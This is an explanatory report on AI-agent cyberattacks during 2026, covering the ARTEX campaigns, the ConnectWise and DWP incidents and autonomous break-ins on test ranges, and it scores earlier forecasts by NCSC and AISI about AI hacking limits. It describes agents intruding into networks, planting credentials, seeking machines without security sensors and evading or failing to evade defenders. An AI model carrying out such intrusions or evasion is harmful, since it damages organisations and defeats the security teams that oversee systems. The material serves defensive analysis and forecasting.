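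| Length of attack | Average response of 5 minutes | Average response of 4 hours | Average response of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 37% | 98% | over 99% |
| 3 hours | almost 0% | 47% | 88% |
| 3 days | almost 0% | almost 0% | 5% |

An attacker who needs only five minutes gains little from stealth if a person has to read the alert before responding. In the ConnectWise case, agents made more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes. ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on October 15 but did not discover the unauthorised access until October 17, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). Greater stealth would have helped the attackers little in the first few minutes.

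Storm-0940's password guessing was also extremely fast, but automatic account lockouts stopped almost 98% of it. Guessing so fast produced more failed logins, and slower guessing, spread over weeks, might have avoided the lockouts.

Fast agents also leave more evidence. Meyers told CyberScoop that a person typing commands usually managed up to 40 an hour, whereas agents in ARTEX could exceed 1,500. If each command carries the same risk of detection, an hour of that activity gives defenders as many chances to notice it as about 37 hours of a person's typing.

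An agent attack can also take days. In a campaign described by Kaspersky, attackers broke into a network by hand and then installed an implant controlled by an AI agent. The agent spread to several machines and exported a database in less than an hour, but the whole operation, from deploying the agent to taking over the administrators' accounts, took three to four days. An intruder who takes that long has to stay hidden from a security team that usually responds within four hours.

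Detection hurts spies the most, because they often want to keep their access for months or years. During the ConnectWise attack, the intruders planted credentials that would have worked until 2028. Huntress found and removed a rogue credential, so breaking in quickly did not give the intruders lasting access there. Vapor Panda's operator evidently worried about detection too. The agents could help avoid it, but the operator had to tell them to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor.

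Criminals can still be arrested after a fast, successful attack. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns* that the risk of arrest limits how much freedom attackers can give an agent, because the agent may leave evidence or enter the wrong network. South Korean police have arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). The agents' detectable activity may have had nothing to do with those arrests.

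Defenders can also exploit agents' poor judgment. Microsoft recommends decoys and "fake wins", false evidence of success that leads an agent to stop. @IT reports that these measures reduced attack traffic and gave accurate warnings. This supports Deng and colleagues' argument that agents have trouble telling a real weakness from a trap. But the agents were probably running mostly on cheap models, and a better model might check more carefully whether it had really succeeded.

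Attacks by AI agents may become less noisy. Attackers already vary their network addresses and identifying labels to get past simple filters, and the NCSC warns that future scaffolds may have stealth built in. For now, speed substitutes well for stealth in quick thefts from organisations that respond slowly, but poorly in long operations or against automatic blocking.

### Later cases

By late November, more victims had been reported. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* reports that attackers who apparently used ARTEX stole data from three American intelligence agencies, including the CIA, and that another ARTEX attack forced the European Commission to shut down two staff applications. The article gives no technical detail and dates ARTEX's release to 2025, a year too early, so these cases need better confirmation.

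The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, detected an attack on the night of Thursday, November 26. A range of services went offline, and several were still unavailable on Saturday, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Payments continued as normal, and the department had found no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal data.

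Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. But the government had not named the tools, the methods or the people responsible, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions against treating the government's assessment as a final forensic finding. The attackers may have used an agent for the whole intrusion, or only asked a chatbot for help. The department also has not disclosed when they first got in, so it is unclear whether the defenders caught them within minutes or after weeks.

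## How predicted limits turned out

The attacks of 2026 came sooner than British officials had expected. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the National Cyber Security Centre judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely in that period. A year later, AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would take over its Zero Energy network, but two did the first time AISI used it. Forecasts from early 2024 were more accurate, at least until their deadlines. Predictions that agents would struggle against active defenders have also held so far, but few people have tested them.

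### Descriptions that readers took as forecasts

In May 2024, AISI found that publicly available models solved more than half of a set of puzzles for high-school students. On puzzles for university students, the models could sometimes reverse-engineer a file but made no progress on the other kinds. They did about equally well on AISI's private puzzles, so they probably hadn't memorised the answers. The finding described only the models available at the time, so later models don't make it wrong, but anyone who cited it in 2026 as a limit of AI was misusing it.

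The same applies to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. TechInformed headlined its summary *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. The headline was a fair account of the published research as of February 2026. Even in April, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in only three of ten attempts.

| Who and when | Description | What happened next |
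|---|---|---|
| AISI, May 2024 | Models "struggled with university-level problems" | Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, solved 59% of NYU CTF Bench, a suite written for students |
| DSIT, December 2025 | Length of some tasks "roughly doubling every eight months" | AISI's estimate fell to 4.7 months in February 2026, and the next models beat that trend too |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February 2026 | No reliable end-to-end attacks without people | GPT-6 Astra, released in September, completed 11 of 11 uninterrupted runs on a hardened network with automated protection but no security team |
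| Irregular, September 2026 | No successful attacks on fully hardened targets | Still true of GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Peter Haigh of the NCSC, December 2026 | No evidence that a model could evade a capable security team | Still true |

Critics had good reasons to doubt Anthropic's claim that Claude did 80–90% of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign, but their published doubts concerned one claim about one model. Those doubts were not evidence that agents would still need human help ten months later, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face.

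### The forecasts

Many of the dated forecasts come from the NCSC, which published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024. The table below also includes predictions that agents would soon become more dangerous, because listing only failed sceptical forecasts would make sceptics look worse than they were. For example, *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense* quotes a May 2026 warning that organisations had three to five months to get ahead of attackers.

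| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome so far | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | More advanced uses "unlikely to be realised before 2025" | End of 2024 | Held | The best models scored 0% on AISI's expert tasks before April 2025 |
| NCSC, January 2024 | No help for novices in moving between machines | About January 2026 | Probably held | Almost nobody completed the harder attacks in RAND's trial |
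| NCSC, 2024 Annual Review | AI will help defence more than attackers | None | Open | No agreed measure |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" | 2027 | Probably wrong | The Hugging Face break-in |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Skilled attackers will use AI automation "to aid evasion and scalability" | 2027 | Right about scale, little sign of evasion | ARTEX campaigns |
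| Schneier on Security, 2025 | The best human hackers have an edge only "for now" | None | Open, but early on stealth | Flat evasion scores in September 2026 |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | Planning failures will persist in newer models without a planner and memory | None | Doubtful | Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones with simple, general methods |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | Better tooling will not stop defenders' traps from working | None | Held so far | Microsoft's decoys reduced attack traffic |
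| Warning in *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*, May 2026 | Three to five months to "outpace the adversary" | October 2026 | Early | Most known attackers were still using much weaker models |
| AISI, 2026 | No model released in 2026 will solve Zero Energy | End of 2026 | Wrong | Two did |
| NCSC, December 2026 | Open-weight models will likely match Astra | End of 2027 | Open | |

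This sample is too small and uneven to show whether sceptics or alarmists forecast better. Two British government bodies made over half of the forecasts, partly because they publish dated judgements that others can check. Sceptics who wrote only that agents "can't hack" set no deadline, so they can't be scored fairly.

### What the NCSC got right and wrong

In January 2024, the NCSC rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack over the next two years. It expected AI to help most with tricking people, for example with convincing emails. It expected AI to give skilled groups minimal help with lateral movement and novices none, because this work, like finding flaws and writing exploits, would still depend on human expertise.

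The 2024 forecast for novices held until about its deadline, but it would have been badly wrong if extended by a few months. In RAND's trial of people using chatbots, which ended in January 2026, AI made a clear difference only on the easiest attack. In RAND's follow-up, the agents of April 2026 solved every challenge without expert instructions.

The forecast for skilled groups was less accurate. If Anthropic's figure of 80–90% is even roughly right, a state-backed group got far more technical help in September 2025 than the NCSC had expected by then. The NCSC also expected advanced uses to be restricted to attackers with good training data, money and expertise in both AI and hacking. In the best-documented cases, attackers used a general-purpose model that someone else had trained. However, the NCSC had called it a realistic possibility that these barriers would matter less as better models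 spread.

The NCSC's best-known forecast, from May 2025, is harder to judge. It was that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop" for advanced attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company with working detection, without anyone directing them. A defender of the forecast could argue that this attack wasn't advanced, since most of the agents' actions achieved nothing, and that no spy or criminal was behind it. GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda did keep people involved at important points.

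The forecast was therefore a reasonable guide to how attackers would work but probably wrong about what agents could do. Zero Energy supports this, although the network had no security team. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" to mean a chance of roughly 25–35%, so about three in ten events they call unlikely should happen even if they are perfectly calibrated. One surprise doesn't show that the NCSC's method was bad, but an organisation that read "unlikely" as "safe to ignore until 2027" made a mistake.

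Two other judgements in the same assessment have held up well. The NCSC thought it highly likely that the most significant development would come from AI-assisted work on finding flaws and writing exploits. Developers and their testers reported some of the fastest progress in 2026 in that area. The NCSC also warned that technical surprise was likely.

### How AISI's expectations fell behind

AISI fitted its doubling times to past results and said they were "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Extending the trend from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an eight-month doubling time would have put an 80% horizon of eight hours at the end of 2028. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six AISI tasks that were eight hours or longer.

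The published estimate was also out of date. AISI had reached an internal estimate of 4.7 months in February 2026, two months after DSIT announced eight months, but did not publish it until May. By then, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had outpaced the new estimate too.

AISI's forecast for Zero Energy had much less time to go wrong, eight months at most, because the institute began building its harder ranges after testing Mythos Preview in April 2026. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, according to Engadget. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), citing The Register, reports that two of the three models also finished much faster than AISI's human testers had anticipated.

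The router error makes this prediction's failure less clear, because it let the agents skip the outer machines. They might have failed on the network as designed, at least in some runs. But a forecaster who knew about the error and still expected the range to last all year would have been wrong.

According to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, AISI kept revising its forecasts upwards during 2026, and progress still outpaced them. Random errors should have led to some downward revisions too, so the run of upward ones suggests that AISI consistently gave too little weight to recent acceleration, a common mistake when a trend speeds up.

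The institute now warns that models may overtake new ranges before it finishes building them. Zero Energy took five months to build, long enough for the time horizon to roughly double at a doubling time of 4.7 months, or more than triple at the doubling time of about 2.9 months implied by AISI's tests with larger token budgets. A network designed to be twice as hard as the best model can manage could therefore be within models' reach by the day it opens.

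### Limits that still hold

Three predicted weaknesses have survived into December 2026:

- **Stealth.** GPT-6 Astra did hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's evasion tasks.
- **Defended networks.** In *Synthetic APTs*, none of the ten attacks on the defended military network succeeded, although all ten on the company network did.
- **Fully hardened targets.** Irregular saw no model break into one in September or November.

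These limits are real but have not lasted long. Irregular's two rounds of tests were only about two months apart. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy would have looked like a firm limit in August, but a model released in September overcame it. Only failures on the same targets across several model generations would show that stealth or hardened software is a different kind of obstacle.

Predictions about defended networks have also had fewer chances to fail. Testers have run dozens of models on CTFs and at least ten on The Last Ones, but only one model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, has attacked the military network. Similarly, Haigh's statement that Zero Energy provides no evidence of evasion is true because there was nobody to evade, so evasion wasn't tested.

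Deng and colleagues' prediction about traps has slightly better support, since Microsoft's decoys worked in attacks on real systems. But most of the attacking agents were probably running on cheap models, so the prediction has not yet been tested on a frontier model.

### Warnings that came early

The three-to-five-month window given in the warning ended between August and October 2026. ARTEX attacks were under way by August, so the prediction that more AI attacks would come soon was correct. But the article that quotes the warning was about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and there is little sign that attackers had comparable models by October. The FBI found that they mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models. Kimi K3, a stronger open model released in July, could not turn any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws into full control.

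The essay on Schneier on Security was also premature in listing getting past the security software on a target's machines among the skills already becoming automated. A year later, GPT-6 Astra still failed about half the time on Irregular's evasion tasks, and ARTEX by default did nothing to disguise its activity. Attackers had automated a few simple tricks, such as changing their network addresses, but stealth lagged well behind the other skills on the list.

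Some warnings are too vague to check. In January 2024, the NCSC predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. Its incident team handled 430 incidents in the year covered by its 2024 Annual Review, up from 371 the year before. The increase fits the forecast, but it could have had many causes, and nobody can say how many of the extra 59 incidents involved AI.

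Both warnings that could be checked against what happened were premature, because the best model's capabilities take time to reach attackers. Developers restricted access to Mythos Preview, and criminals had cheaper tools that worked well enough against weak passwords. A prediction about what agents can do may come true in tests a year before it comes true in attacks.

### Why forecasters misjudged the limits

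Many testers stopped their agents too soon. AISI acknowledges that the token limit and simple scaffold in its time-horizon tests artificially lower success rates. The results are useful for measuring progress but are poor evidence of what a model can't do, and people easily use the same published number for both. Weak scaffolds also hid capability in 2025, as the gains from Incalmo showed.

Showing that a model can't do something takes more than a low test score. In November 2024, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, and the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which sets out how a developer might make such a claim. The developer would describe the ways a model could cause unacceptable harm, choose test tasks to represent them, set the test conditions, and show that the model fails. Each step has to support the next. The template was a proof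 of concept and did not predict that models would remain incapable.

The test conditions are the easiest step to get wrong. With a limit of 10 million tokens, no model would have completed The Last Ones, and a developer could have presented that as evidence of inability. Too few attempts can also mislead, since a model that fails ten times out of ten could still, at the 95% confidence level, succeed about a quarter of the time. The argument for inability has to remain true for as long as people use the model, even if someone later builds a better scaffold. If a new scaffold makes the argument false, the developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one.

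This kind of argument no longer works for OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI says models were nowhere near the Critical level when it first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Less than three years later, it decided that Astra had reached that level.

New papers that tested old models caused further errors. If researchers test a model six months after its release and take another six months to publish, their results describe a model that is already a year old. If the best time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in that year. The International AI Safety Report could only summarise existing research, so it had the same kind of delay. Readers can correct for this by checking which model a study tested before looking at its publication date.

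Forecasters can miss a sudden change in results even when their data is current. Small errors compound over a long attack, so a model that always fails can be only slightly less reliable at each step than one that nearly always succeeds.

AISI seems to have learned to word its negative results cautiously. According to Infobae, it noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, might do so with more time, more computation or a different setup. Citing the result as proof that Sol cannot attack a hardened network would therefore claim more than AISI did.

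### A forecast to check in 2027

Alongside the Zero Energy results, Haigh forecast that open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's will likely become available in 2027. According to Help Net Security, he based this on AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months.

The forecast's deadline allows for a longer lag than any AISI has measured. At the longest measured lag, ten months, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra in July 2027. The forecast fails only if the lag grows to almost 16 months, which could happen if the jump in spring 2026 depended on methods that developers of open models can't easily copy.

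With a lag of four to seven months, an open model should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. If the open models of late 2026 also fall short, the lag is probably getting longer.

Whoever scores the forecast will have to decide what "comparable" means, and the result could depend on the test they use. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on The Last Ones but much further behind at writing exploits. Zero Energy is the obvious choice, but AISI plans to fix the router error in the next version. An open model that fails on the repaired network might have passed the original version, which Astra took, so AISI would need to keep that version for a fair comparison.
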